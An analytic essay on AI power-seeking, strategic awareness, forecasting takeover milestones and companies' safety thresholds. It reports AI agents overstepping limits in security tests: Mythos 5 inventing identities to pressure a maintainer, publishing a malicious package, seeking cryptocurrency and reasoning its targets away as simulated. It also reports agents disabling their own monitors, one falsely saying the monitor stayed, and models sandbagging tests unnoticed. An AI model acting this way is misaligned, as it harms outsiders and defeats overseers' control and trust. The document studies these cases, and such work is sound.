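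Summerfield and colleagues (2025), also at AISI, argue in *Lessons from a Chimp* that research on scheming AI risks repeating this history. They say researchers in both fields attribute human traits to their subjects too readily, rely on striking anecdotes, and lack a clear theory of what they are looking for. On this view, a phrase such as "the model tried to save itself" can include an interpretation that the experiment has not tested. An agent that follows a forceful instruction in a contrived story may show only that it follows instructions. Summerfield and colleagues call for stricter research and do not claim that AI could never scheme.

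The criticism about anecdotes is strongest against single transcripts that circulate without any account of how often the behaviour occurs. It is weaker against the arithmetic experiment, which compared the same model on the same kind of problem under different incentives, and against the blackmail study, which removed the motives one at a time. A defender can also answer that a study of what models can do needs only to show that a behaviour is possible, and Meinke and colleagues put "capable" in their title. A defender who answers this way concedes that such studies give little evidence of how models usually behave.

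The complaint about human traits is harder to answer. These experiments do not show that a model wanted to survive. But Carlsmith's definition of strategic awareness does not mention wanting, and researchers can test for strategic awareness by changing the facts and seeing whether the model's plan changes. Whether an agent has its own reasons for seeking power matters more for his later premises.

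Another difficulty is that researchers wrote the stories. By the summer of 2026, models had done comparable things that nobody had scripted.

### AISI's July test

In July 2026 AISI was comparing how well seven models could break into two simulated computer networks and find a protected piece of data. AISI had deliberately given the models internet access and had the developers' safeguards against hacking switched off, to learn the most the models could do. On 28 July AISI's security team noticed unusual data leaving one of the systems.

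UK AISI's *Incident Report* counts 19 actions against real people or organisations, in 10 of the 122 runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and GPT-5.6 Sol took two, both in a single run. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 went out of bounds in nine of its 43 runs, or about one in five.

In the worst run, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public software project. It researched the people who ran the project, invented several identities and used them to press the maintainer to accept the code. When somebody challenged it in public, it tried to hide what it had done. The maintainer refused the code. In another case, an agent posted public messages offering to cooperate with other agents on the same challenge, and later agents found and used the accounts it had left behind. AISI found no evidence of real harm.

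These actions look more like strategic awareness than anything seen in the staged experiments. The agent had worked out that it needed one person's approval to achieve its aim, and that apparent pressure from several people might change his mind. It had not been instructed to deceive anyone. UK AISI reports that in some runs a faulty prompt made the challenge look impossible within the rules, which may have pushed the agents towards desperate methods. But some agents behaved the same way when they had everything they needed to solve it properly.

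### Anthropic's four incidents

In its September assessment, Anthropic describes four incidents, covering seven runs, in which Claude models broke into real systems during security exercises. The models were told in their prompts that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. Anthropic scanned about 481 million transcripts for other cases and found none of similar or greater severity.

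The most serious incident again involved Mythos 5. It decided to publish a malicious package on PyPI, the public library from which most users of the programming language Python install software. It needed an email account to register, so it looked for a phone number to get one, and then for cryptocurrency to pay for the number. It eventually found another way to register. Fifteen outside machines installed the package, all apparently belonging to security companies that check new software, and the model used leaked credentials from one company to get into that company's live database.

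Mythos 5's search for money is a small, real example of instrumental convergence, because cryptocurrency was useful for its task only as a means to the next step.

Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed the company was part of the exercise because it shared the fictional target's name. It attacked much less often in replays with added clues that nobody had authorised the attack. An unreleased research model tested whether its internet connection was real, wrongly concluded that it was inside a complete replica, and stopped when it discovered the mistake. Stopping may have been luck, since the model kept attacking in most replays.

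### How Mythos 5 explained the evidence away

In July Anthropic said that the models attacked real targets because they believed they were in a simulation. Two months later it withdrew that explanation and said it should not have drawn such strong conclusions from what the models said about themselves. Summerfield and colleagues had warned about this sort of mistake, although here the more careful study made the behaviour look worse.

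Anthropic showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 each result from the PyPI run separately, without the surrounding context. The copies judged 79% of the results to be evidence of a real system. During the incident, the model clearly labelled incoming evidence as real in about 1% of its actions. It could read the evidence correctly, but it rarely did so while pursuing its plan.

The researchers then replayed the moment when Mythos 5 was about to commit itself to the package, and added signs that the internet was real. The share of replays in which the model's output acknowledged this rose from about 11% to 88%, but the model went on acting outside the exercise about 45% of the time with or without these signs. It abandoned its original route to publishing the package only when a line in the output explicitly stated that the machine was on the public internet. Even then, it looked for a simulated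 way to publish instead in 22% of replays.

AISI's analysis of its own incident, published in October, found the same habit. Järviniemi and colleagues listed 15 bad arguments that models gave for thinking the maintainer was simulated. Mythos 5 often pointed out that his project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, though many human programmers keep such files. It sometimes argued that no proper exercise would let it attack an outsider, so the maintainer could not be one. All 15 arguments supported the conclusion that would let the attack continue. The researchers call this motivated reasoning and suspect that training rewards models for reaching whatever conclusion lets them finish a task, but they had too little information about Anthropic's training to confirm it.

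This resembles Carlsmith's example of an AI that gets around its own aversion to lying. Mythos 5 generally described attacks on real outsiders as wrong, then found reasons to think its targets weren't real.

To measure how common the behaviour was, the AISI team ran eight models through 100 simulated scenarios, each with a stated target and an opportunity to attack somebody else. They recorded how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider and, when it didn't, the main explanation in its reasoning.

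| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason for not doing so |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of bounds or harmful |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of bounds or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Out of bounds or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of bounds or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |
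| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of bounds or harmful |

GPT-5.5's clean record is less reassuring than Opus 5.5's, because a more capable model with the same attitude might get past the obstacles. This may partly explain why OpenAI's later models attacked more often, an increase that UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reported in September. Anthropic's newer models did much better than Mythos 5, but they also suspected much more often that their alignment was being tested, so the improvement may be smaller than it looks. In Anthropic's own reconstruction, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 still took harmful actions about 30% of the time, compared with about 80% for Mythos 5.

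### Seeking power or finishing the job

Anthropic attributes the models' behavior in its four incidents to a combination of biased reasoning and recklessness. It found no sign that the models had goals beyond the exercise, worked with other agents or tried to evade oversight. One of its experiments, which inserted a reminder that only the systems named in the task were in bounds, supports this reading particularly well. Mythos 5 stopped 90% of the time when the reminder was the last thing it had read, but 40% of the time when it had taken three more steps since reading it. This looks more like a model continuing what it was already doing than one carrying out a secret plan for power, which it would have little reason to drop at a reminder and then resume.

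OpenAI paused internal access to a model built for long tasks after the model misbehaved in ways that earlier tests had missed. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) explains that persistence helps such models solve hard problems but also gives them more opportunities to take unwanted actions.

Two cases from October fit that explanation less well. The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026) identifies the agents as GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, both doing routine coding work inside the company. Each weakened the software that monitored it for misbehaviour. One had been told not to send messages while it searched a workplace chat, and took this as a reason to silence security alerts. The other falsely told its user it had left the monitor in place. According to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own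 monitoring* (2026), both had considered whether to keep the safeguards. OpenAI said the behaviour might be "benign" over-persistence, but that it had no satisfying explanation yet.

Both agents had an ordinary task that seemed to call for the change, so neither case needs to be explained by a wish to escape supervision. The false denial is more worrying, though a model might also give one through careless reporting. Researchers could test these explanations by comparing how often agents remove monitors with how often they remove other equally inconvenient components. If they removed monitors no more often, carelessness would be the better explanation.

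A third interpretation is that models act out stories about AI from their training data. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard et al., 2026) trained small language models on varying amounts of text about AI behaving well or badly, and found that discussion of misaligned AI made the models less aligned. This could explain some of the dramatic behavior in the blackmail scenario, which resembles the plot of many films. It is a poor explanation for an agent searching for a phone number to register an email account. A model that seized control because it was imitating a story would also be as dangerous as one that did so for any other reason.

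Carlsmith's argument is about power as a means to other objectives, so reckless behavior can support it too, though people who debate whether AI agents are power-seeking or reckless sometimes assume otherwise. An agent that deceives a maintainer and looks for money in order to finish a hacking challenge is seeking a little power as a means to finishing it. If such agents are only reckless, that is reassuring mainly about the scale and duration of their power-seeking, because an agent that cares only about its present task has no use for power once the task is over.

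### How far models have strategic awareness

Within a single task, the best agents of 2026 use a working knowledge of small-scale power. Mythos 5 inferred that it could use money to buy a phone number, the number to help get an email account, and the account to publish software that would run on other people's machines. In AISI's test, it predicted how several apparent supporters would affect one person's decision, chose its next steps accordingly, and changed them when they failed. This goes well beyond answering questions about power, and well beyond what Carlsmith saw in the systems of 2021.

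He also asked for reasonable accuracy, and the same agent did badly on this. For most of the PyPI run, its reasoning described real companies as actors in an exercise. An attacker who thought the police were actors would make serious mistakes, and an agent with the same false belief would plan poorly for anything that depended on how governments respond. The failure may be shallow, however, because Mythos 5 could recognise the evidence when it saw it outside the task. A modest change in training might therefore give a later model the accuracy without the restraint.

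The evidence is weakest at the scale that matters most for disempowerment. AISI saw no agent try to break out of the system that contained it, and Anthropic's agents never left the exercises they had been set. In the experiments on replacement, models could plan around a threat to themselves when a document described it, but the plans were short and the researchers had supplied the motive. Nobody has published a case of an agent that accurately judged its own long-term position and gathered resources its task didn't need. So far, the evidence suggests that today's best agents have a weak, local strategic awareness, which they apply to accounts, credentials and individual people but not yet to institutions.

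## Could anyone tell when such a milestone is reached?

It can be hard to tell whether a system understands power, even with a detailed record of what it did. Mythos 5 used accounts, searched for money and applied social pressure to get what its task required, but it mistook real companies for actors in an exercise. Two judges might agree on all the facts and still disagree about whether it had strategic awareness. Other milestones defined by danger are even harder to observe, so a government waiting for one might not notice when it is reached, and a forecaster might never learn whether her predicted date was right.

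### One definition, two forecasts

One of the 21 superforecasters who answered Carlsmith's questions in 2022 gave two sets of answers, one for each of two definitions of "strategic awareness". Carlsmith averaged each pair in the spreadsheet he published, because the extra forecasts distorted the median. The average for APS systems by 2070 was 91.5%, the highest figure in the group. Two probabilities with that average must both be at least 83%, so the choice of definition changed this forecaster's estimate by at most 17 points. The choice mattered little because 2070 was far enough away that both kinds of system seemed likely by then. For a date three years away, the same person might have thought the milestone likely under one definition but unlikely under the other.

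Carlsmith's definition of "strategic awareness" requires "reasonable accuracy" about the effects of power but doesn't specify how accurate is enough, so it can be read in several ways. Forethought's *Design sketches* uses the term in an unrelated sense, for people's own grasp of what is happening and what is likely to happen next, which Forethought hopes AI tools will improve.

More familiar terms have the same problem. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* reports that superforecasters in a 2022 tournament gave a 50% chance that advanced AI would exist by 2060. When a follow-up survey defined AGI as cheap AI that could fully replace human labour, or a comparably profound change, they gave it a 13% chance by 2070.

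Even a carefully drafted milestone can be ambiguous. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics spent eight weeks in 2023 looking for questions whose answers would bring their views closer together. One criterion required an AI to avoid being switched off when operating "in the wild". A reader noticed that this could mean either opening accounts with several cloud companies and starting a new copy whenever one was lost, or breaking into secured private computing clusters. The reader thought that, for a leading model that needs specialised hardware, the second would be much harder than the other criteria and would take a team of human engineers.

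The two groups also estimated when AI would displace humans as "the primary force that determines what happens in the future". The worried group's median was 2045 and the sceptics' was 2450. Yet they nearly agreed about ability, giving an 88% and a 90% chance that by 2100 AI would exceed people in more than 95% of economically relevant domains. Part of the 405-year gap is real disagreement about what would follow from that ability. But a commenter on the study wondered whether the question covered a future in which people defer to AI advisers that truly represent their interests, or slowly turn themselves into AIs. Depending on how they read the question, two people who pictured the same future could have given very different dates.

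### Abilities that nobody can try out

Critch and Krueger call an AI prepotent if people couldn't stop the changes it brings about even if everyone agreed to. Observing this directly would require all of humanity to try to stop the AI and fail. Otherwise, an analyst has to infer prepotence from narrower evidence. She can measure whether an AI breaks into a test network, but not how a government would respond to losing its real ones. Similarly, military planners can count an enemy's tanks accurately and still be wrong about who would win the war.

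Milestones for automated research have the same defect, because they are defined by hypothetical firings that no company will carry out as a test. Cotra, writing in Planned Obsolescence, once defined full automation of AI research as the point when the leading company could fire all its technical staff and lose less than 25% of its speed, a threshold she calls fairly arbitrary. The *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* defines the AI Futures Project's Automated Coder by whether the leading company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.

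A company could send its researchers on holiday instead, but a short trial would prove little. In the spring of 2026, Cotra thought that agents left alone would probably get badly stuck and stop making progress within weeks, so a convincing trial would have to last for months. A company racing its competitors would be reluctant to do without its researchers for that long.

Tests of individual abilities can mislead too, because models can increasingly detect when they are being tested. A model that deliberately did badly on a hacking test, as Claude 3.5 Sonnet seems to have done on arithmetic, would look safer than it was.

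### Milestones without a clear date

The way AI is deployed can make some milestones hard to date. In Planned Obsolescence, Cotra expects an ambiguous period before AI becomes self-sufficient, when robots are everywhere, AIs do most of the research, and people still do a few tasks. It would be unclear how hard those last people were to replace. For example, an outsider couldn't tell whether a mine kept three technicians because only they could repair the pumps or because their manager never got round to automating their jobs.

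Her milestone of research adequacy, when AIs could make some progress in AI research without people, may pass unnoticed for a simpler reason. Tens of thousands of agents writing terrible code might advance the field slightly over some years. But people would do the research so much better that nobody would hand it over to the agents at that stage, so nobody would find out whether they could make progress alone.

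A point of no return can be dated only in retrospect. Suppose a parliament rejects strict limits on AI in 2028. That vote was a setback if the next parliament passes the limits and they work, but the same vote may have been the last real chance if AI becomes impossible to restrain in 2030. Even in 2035, a historian would have to judge whether the limits would have worked and whether another plan was still available in 2029. Gradual losses are even harder to identify, since Forethought considers gradual disempowerment very difficult to notice without better tools for understanding events.

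Permanence is another obstacle, because no one can observe that a loss will last forever. The Forecasting Research Institute's project counted either extinction or an "unrecoverable collapse" as an existential catastrophe. A collapse qualified if world output stayed below $1 trillion a year, or the population stayed below one million, continuously for at least a million years. This definition is exact, but no one could confirm that a collapse met it until a million years had passed.

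### Bets that nobody can collect

Metaculus' *Conditional Trees* (2024) includes a forecasting question on whether AI will cause the human population to fall below 5,000 before 2100. If it does, there will probably be no website left to record the outcome, and any survivors will be unlikely to care about their forecasting scores.

In a real-money market, the problem would distort the forecast as well as the payout. A trader who bets on extinction can't spend her winnings if she is right, so only people betting against it can profit. The price of a bet on extinction would therefore fall towards zero, whatever traders believed.

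A loan lets people bet on a catastrophe without having to settle the bet after one. Suppose a sceptic gives a worried friend $100 now, and she promises to repay $150 in ten years if the world is still there. Ignoring interest, she breaks even if the chance of disaster is one in three, since her expected repayment is then $100. But the loan works only for disasters that would wipe out the debt. It doesn't help with a milestone such as takeover capability, because everyone may still be alive and disagree about whether it has been reached.

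If a takeover left people alive, the organisation that ran the question might still exist, but an AI that controlled the country could prevent it from announcing the result or persuade it that nothing had happened.

### Rewriting one question until someone could settle it

Suppose a forecasting site receives this draft:

> Will an AI able to disempower humanity exist by 2030?

In a milestone's wording, "able" could mean a one in a hundred chance of success or near certainty, and "by 2030" may or may not include that year. *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) explains how a team at the Forecasting Research Institute turned vague prompts like these into usable questions. The team drafted several versions of each question and checked whether any could resolve "yes" without the thing people cared about happening, or "no" when it had happened. They also adjusted thresholds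 so that the answer was not almost certain in advance.

The draft first needs exact terms:

> Before 1 January 2031, will there be an AI system that, if it tried, would have at least an even chance of gaining lasting control of most national governments within two years, against the defences people have at the time?

Two people who agreed on all the facts would now be more likely to give the same answer. But the question no longer covers the slow loss of influence that Kulveit and colleagues describe, a takeover by several different AIs that cooperate, or a small group of people who seize power with an obedient AI. It also excludes a system with a 40% chance of success, which most people would still find worrying. Nobody could settle even this narrower question, because it concerns an attempt that may never happen.

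The writer could hand the judgement to people:

> In January 2031, will more than half of a panel of 30 specialists, chosen in advance, judge that such a system existed before 1 January 2031?

A panel could vote on whether a milestone had been reached. There is a precedent for relying on someone's judgement in this way, since the 2022 tournament included a question on whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2030 that AGI existed. Superforecasters gave it 1%. A vote produces a clear result, but forecasters would then be predicting the panel's opinions, and its members would see only what companies chose to show them. The choice of members could also decide the outcome. In the 2023 project, after eight weeks of reading and discussion, the worried group's median probability of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 was 20% and the sceptics' was 0.12%, so a panel drawn mostly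 from one group would mostly give that group's answer.

Readers may also misunderstand the numbers. The Institute's long-running expert panel, LEAP, forecast what share of its own members would choose each of three scenarios of AI progress in December 2030. A commenter on *Introducing LEAP* objected that such figures don't seem to be probabilities. Someone who is certain that 30% of the panel will pick the rapid scenario should answer 30%, even though she is also certain that it won't be the most popular choice.

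To remove opinion as far as possible, the writer can replace the whole ability with a test of one part:

> Before 1 January 2031, will METR or a government AI testing institute publish a finding that an AI system, without human help, earned money, rented computers from commercial providers, copied itself onto them, and kept a copy running for 30 days while a professional security team tried to remove it?

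The phrase "from commercial providers" addresses the ambiguity that the reader found in the 2023 criterion, and people could observe the event. But a narrow program that was good only at renting servers might pass without being a threat to any government. An AI that was superb at persuasion and political strategy might never take the test, because its owners had already given it all the computers it needed. The test is also hard to run. If the testers let the AI use real money and the open internet, the test is itself a small version of the disaster, but if they simulate everything, the AI may notice that the test isn't real.

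One rule is still missing, for the case where nobody publishes anything:

> If no such finding appears before 1 January 2031, the question resolves "no".

Anyone could now settle the question in an afternoon. But a "no" could mean that AI can't do this, that nobody ran the test, or that a company kept the result private. Forecasters therefore have to guess whether results will be published as well as what AI will be able to do. Epoch AI suspects that forecasters underestimated progress on the hacking benchmark Cybench partly because they overestimated companies' reluctance to report it. The question's writer could cancel it if no test takes place, but then years of forecasting might produce no result.

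The final version closely resembles one of the best short-term questions from the 2023 project: whether METR or a similar group would find by 2030 that AI had dangerous abilities such as copying itself autonomously and avoiding shutdown. The median pair of worried and sceptical participants differed by 22.7 percentage points on the risk of catastrophe. Learning the answer was expected to narrow that gap to about 21.5 points, so a question that people can settle may still leave nearly all of their disagreement in place.

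### Scoring the ingredients of a takeover

If one test covers too little, a collection of tests might do better. PauseAI and the Existential Risk Observatory's *Releasing TakeOverBench.com* announced such a collection in January 2026. The website's list of nine dangerous capabilities, including hacking, persuasion, long-term planning and self-copying, comes from a 2023 paper on testing AI for extreme risks. The makers match existing public benchmarks to these capabilities, and the capabilities to four scenarios in which AI could take over through weapons of mass destruction, persuasion, self-improvement, or collusion between AIs in powerful positions.

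The makers acknowledge that many of the benchmarks have not been run on the latest models, and that academics have given little attention to how a takeover would work. They also acknowledge that nobody knows the red lines, the level of each ability at which a takeover becomes possible. Even if the red lines were known, a benchmark might not measure the ability reliably.

A dispute soon after TakeOverBench launched shows how hard it is to set a red line. The site first set 100% on its planning scale at a time horizon of 8 hours, which one of its makers admitted was somewhat arbitrary. A commenter from METR objected that METR's working lower bound was 40 hours, then softened this to an initial guess at a warning threshold. Within a week, the site changed its scale to 40 hours. TakeOverBench's *Benchmarks* later gave Claude Opus 4.5 a score of 12%, for a horizon of 4.8 hours. On the original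 scale, it would have scored 60%. By November METR put the best model at about a working week, which would score 100%. The commenter reasoned that people can't start viable companies on plans that take only a week of work, so an AI with a 40-hour horizon would need some other advantage to do something comparable while evading detection.

The scores also go out of date quickly. In the spring of 2026 the best results for self-copying, persuasion and chemical weapons were all 13 months old, and the top score for self-copying, 68%, belonged to Claude 3.7 Sonnet. For political strategy the site used ForecastBench, which tests how well models predict events, though predicting an election is a very different skill from winning one. The site listed no benchmark for deception, one of the nine capabilities on the original list and the one that would most undermine trust in the other scores.

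TakeOverBench's *AIs at powerful positions take over by colluding* makes a stronger claim than these caveats support. It says that nobody can predict exactly how a takeover would unfold, but claims that scenarios like the one it describes become possible once AIs have the listed capabilities. Because the red lines are unknown, "have the capability" has no definite meaning, so nobody could check the claim.

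Musheno argues in *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* that an impressive skill becomes a dangerous capability only when it materially weakens an obstacle to a particular harm. It is therefore better to interpret a score by first identifying the obstacle. A rise from 50% to 70% on a virology test matters if lack of knowledge was stopping would-be attackers, and matters much less if they mainly lacked a laboratory. TakeOverBench's stories are a first attempt to identify the obstacles. Its scores show which abilities are rising and which nobody has measured lately, but they can't establish when a takeover becomes possible.

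### Nearer events as warnings

Forecasters can also look for events that would change their minds. McCaslin and colleagues interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters about what would make them more or less worried that AI would cause extinction by 2100, and used the answers to write 75 questions about such events. Eight superforecasters then estimated how likely each event was and how it would change their view.

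The researchers ranked the questions by value of information, which measures how much an answer would shift someone's belief on average. The Forecasting Research Institute illustrates the idea with a person who puts the risk at 25% and identifies an event with a 20% chance of happening. If it happens, her estimate falls to 6.2%, and if it doesn't, her estimate rises to 29.7%. The average of the two, weighted by probability, is 0.2 × 6.2 + 0.8 × 29.7 = 25, her original estimate. The two must match because nobody should expect to change her mind in a known direction. An event that would shift her estimate a lot has little value of information if it almost certainly won't happen.

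Three of the best questions were about visible harm:

| Event | Share of the maximum possible value |
|---|---|
| AI causes large-scale deaths and the response is ineffectual, by 2050 | 6.34% |
| AI systems cut off many people's money, votes, movement, internet or access to homes and jobs, by 2030 | 3.55% |
| Developers have to shut down an AI that sought power, by 2050 | 1.59% |

The best of the popular questions that the researchers took from forecasting platforms scored 0.28%. Among questions due by 2030, the new ones were on average nine times as informative. This is a real improvement, but from a small base, and even the top question would remove only about a sixteenth of the uncertainty. The evidence is also thin, because it comes from eight people who spent no more than a minute on each answer.

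The event in the second row of the table, which McCaslin and colleagues call administrative disempowerment, shows how much detail such questions need. It could happen if AI systems in a country limited internet access for more than 10% of the population for at least three months, or if they prevented at least 5% of voting-age citizens from taking part in a national election. Journalists could establish whether either had happened. But a dictator who used AI to run his censorship might also qualify, even though that kind of repression existed before AI.

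The third question requires that developers try to disable or destroy an AI, at a cost of more than $5 million, after it does something such as hacking, manipulating people or acquiring significant resources. OpenAI's pause on internal use of a model that had misbehaved shows how the cost might be disputed. Switching a model off costs very little, but the researchers' lost working time could easily be worth more than $5 million.

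Conditional forecasts have their own weaknesses. On Manifold's *Conditional on the following events*, a play-money market with very little trading, the estimated chance of extinction by 2100 was 34% if administrative disempowerment happened by 2030 and 8% if it did not. If the disempowerment doesn't happen, nobody will learn whether 34% was reasonable. The two numbers also don't imply that preventing the event would cut the risk by 26 points. McCaslin and colleagues did not require the events to cause extinction, and a ban on AI in public offices might remove the warning sign without removing the danger.

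People who disagree may also need different warnings. In the 2023 project, the sceptics' best questions were mostly about lethal technology and demonstrations of AI seeking power, while the worried group cared most about progress on alignment. *Conditional forecasting as model parameterization* suggests that people can learn more by trying out each other's way of breaking a problem into parts than by comparing answers to the same list of questions. Even so, it helps to agree in advance on what would count as bad news, because a sceptic who has written down that a particular demonstration would triple her estimate will find it harder to dismiss the demonstration when it comes.

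### Describing the consequences

Cotra's remedy is to describe the milestone differently. She complains that phrases such as "cognitive tasks" and "virtually all" make people's eyes glaze over, and that people interpret them very differently. She thinks the most reliable way to convey an extreme ability is to illustrate in detail the consequences that made it worth forecasting. Her example is the imagined plague of 2036, after which the AIs would have to cope alone, even with geomagnetic storms.

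Describing the milestone as a specific story makes its meaning much clearer. Someone who believes that AGI already exists will see that she doesn't believe this milestone has been reached, and two forecasters who give different dates will know that they disagree about the world rather than about the definition. But the story doesn't make the milestone observable, because the only full test would be an actual plague. Vivid detail can also make a story seem more likely than it is, and a forecaster who rejects the story may be rejecting just one of its details.

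Milestones defined by consequences can suggest tests in a way that those defined by abstract abilities don't. For her most extreme milestone, AI production supremacy, Cotra considers goals whose achievement an alien could judge once they were explained, such as mining some ore or launching something into space. A government could set similar goals on a smaller scale. It might require a chip plant, with its power supply and suppliers, to run for 90 days with nobody on site, and record every time a person had to step in. Such a trial would miss knowledge that matters only once a decade, and companies might stock up on spare parts beforehand. It would still cost far less than firing everyone, and it would turn Cotra's ambiguous period into a count of interventions that falls over time.

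## How companies and governments have written danger into thresholds

Observable milestones matter more to companies that have promised to act on them than to forecasters, who risk only a poor score. Such a company has to decide whether its latest model has reached the milestone, often within weeks and with rivals close behind. Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic have each published a policy that names the abilities they consider dangerous and explains what they will do when a model has them. Each policy includes something close to planning, strategic awareness or loss of control.

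### Google DeepMind's level for stealth

The 17 April 2026 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* has two grades of threshold. A critical capability level marks an ability that could lead to severe harm if the company took no precautions. A tracked capability level, new in this version, marks a lower danger that the company calls significant. The framework's threshold for misaligned AI is a tracked capability level.

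Google DeepMind has a threshold for instrumental reasoning, or working out which steps serve a goal. A model reaches it when it reasons well enough to discover and use the relevant facts about its setting and to get round basic oversight, so that, without extra precautions, "we cannot rule out the model significantly undermining human control". This is close to Carlsmith's strategic awareness, but the threshold covers only the people and software that oversee the model.

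The company checks its models with "early warning evaluations", in which testers add software and computing power to draw out as much ability as they can. It does not set a pass mark for this level. Phuong and colleagues published tests of the same two abilities in 2025.

Once a model reaches the level, Google DeepMind periodically assesses the remaining risk and adds safeguards, such as monitoring the model's written reasoning, if it finds the risk unacceptable. It can also go ahead without them if it judges the model very unlikely to have the harmful tendencies. These conditions apply to public release and to high-risk uses inside the company, but not to further development. The framework does not state whether any model has reached the level. An outside review, *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, considers the tracked levels an improvement but objects that the company still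 relies on its own judgement, with little accountability to outsiders.

### OpenAI's hacking threshold and the release of Astra

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has thresholds only for dangers that meet five criteria, one of which is that OpenAI can measure the ability. Three areas qualify: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI that improves itself. Several abilities that matter most to theories of AI takeover do not qualify, and OpenAI lists them as research categories instead. These include "long-range autonomy", the ability to "execute a long-horizon sequence of actions" that amounts to a serious attack without human direction, and the ability to survive, replicate, resist shutdown and acquire resources.

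In OpenAI's framework, research categories such as long-range autonomy have no thresholds of their own. If a model shows long-range autonomy and has also reached a threshold in one of the three measured areas, OpenAI requires a report on its safeguards against misalignment. Of the three, only cybersecurity directly requires such safeguards, a critic points out in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*.

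OpenAI sets a High threshold and a Critical threshold for each area it measures. At Critical, its rule is to "halt further development" until it has specified adequate safeguards. In the summer of 2026 it had to apply this rule to a model called Astra. A model is Critical in cybersecurity if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out novel attacks on such systems given only a general aim.

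On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra was Critical. It paused work with Astra that did not yet meet stricter security rules. Agents taking one of OpenAI's hacking tests had also recently broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, which gave OpenAI another reason for caution. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on its latest models and a longer delay for its largest planned training run.

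The evidence on Astra soon became much stronger. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the model scored 100% on a test of turning known flaws into working attacks. The company worried that Astra might have seen the material before, so it built a new test from 20 serious flaws made public more recently. Astra did far better than its predecessor and used two previously unknown flaws. In other tests led by experts, it broke out of a well-defended browser and gained full control of a well-defended operating system.

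OpenAI restarted its largest run on 28 August and declared Astra Critical on 1 September. It released Astra on 3 September, 27 days after the first warning, with limited access to its most advanced hacking abilities.

Whether OpenAI kept its rule depends on how one reads "halt". It stopped some of Astra's development but continued the parts that met its new security requirements. On a strict reading, all development should have stopped until the company had written down its Critical safeguards, which the critic noted in 2025 it had not yet done. OpenAI could reply that it wrote the safeguards as it went along and paused any work that fell short of them. Either way, the threshold led OpenAI to delay a major product and accept monitoring that uses about a fifth as much computing power as the work being monitored. But the Hugging Face break-in helped cause the pause, so this case does not show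 how much a test result would have achieved by itself.

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that when researchers told Astra to do badly on tests on purpose, it could do so without their monitors noticing. OpenAI found Astra better behaved overall than its predecessor, but a model with this ability could mislead a company that relies on tests to learn whether the model has crossed a threshold.

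OpenAI has since begun to rely less on thresholds. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, argues that companies should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. This requirement would apply whatever the model could do, so nobody would first need to decide whether the model had become dangerous.

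### Anthropic's conditional promise to delay

Anthropic used to make the firmest promise. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) publicly committed the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risk acceptable. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the original policy committed the company to pause if it could not put those measures in place in time.

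Anthropic rewrote its *Responsible Scaling Policy* in February 2026. The July 2026 version separates what the company plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic argues that a careful company that pauses alone may make the world less safe, because the developers with the weakest protections would then set the pace and the careful company could no longer do research on the best models. It therefore says it cannot commit unilaterally to its own recommendations.

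Anthropic still promises to delay development in two situations. The first is when it has, or will imminently have, a model able to automate AI research, and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It would then wait until it could make a strong argument that it had contained the catastrophic risk. The second is when there is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make that argument. Anthropic would then wait until it could do the same. It also says it remains free to pause at other times and would strongly consider doing so.

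These promises don't cover the situation that people who worry about a race fear most, in which several companies are close together and at least one is careless. The first promise applies only when one company has a lead, and the second only when all of them are careful.

Karnofsky, who by then worked at Anthropic, expected some people to be upset. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, he says the company had always been able to revise the policy and had warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. A commenter on the LessWrong copy replies that the earlier text presented the commitment as unconditional, and that making it conditional on others is a massive change.

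Both are partly right. Anthropic always kept the power to change its mind, but people outside the company could once point to a threshold and say what should happen when it was reached. The deeper disagreement is about whether a pause by one company would reduce the danger, which depends on how quickly its rivals would catch up and whether its example or the publicity would persuade any of them to stop.

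### A threshold that includes trust

Anthropic's threshold closest to loss of control covers AI systems that people rely on heavily, that have extensive access to sensitive assets, and that have a "moderate capacity for autonomous, goal-directed operation and subterfuge". These conditions must together make it plausible that the AI could, on purpose or by accident, commit sabotage that irreversibly makes a later global catastrophe much more likely. Anthropic expects this to matter first inside AI companies, where a model might interfere with the training of its successors or with the evidence about their safety.

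That is close to Kokotajlo's point of no return. The sabotage need not harm anyone at the time, since the harm is that it lowers the chance of avoiding a later disaster. The threshold covers how people use the AI as well as what it can do, so the same model could be below it as a writing assistant and above it as the supervisor of a training run.

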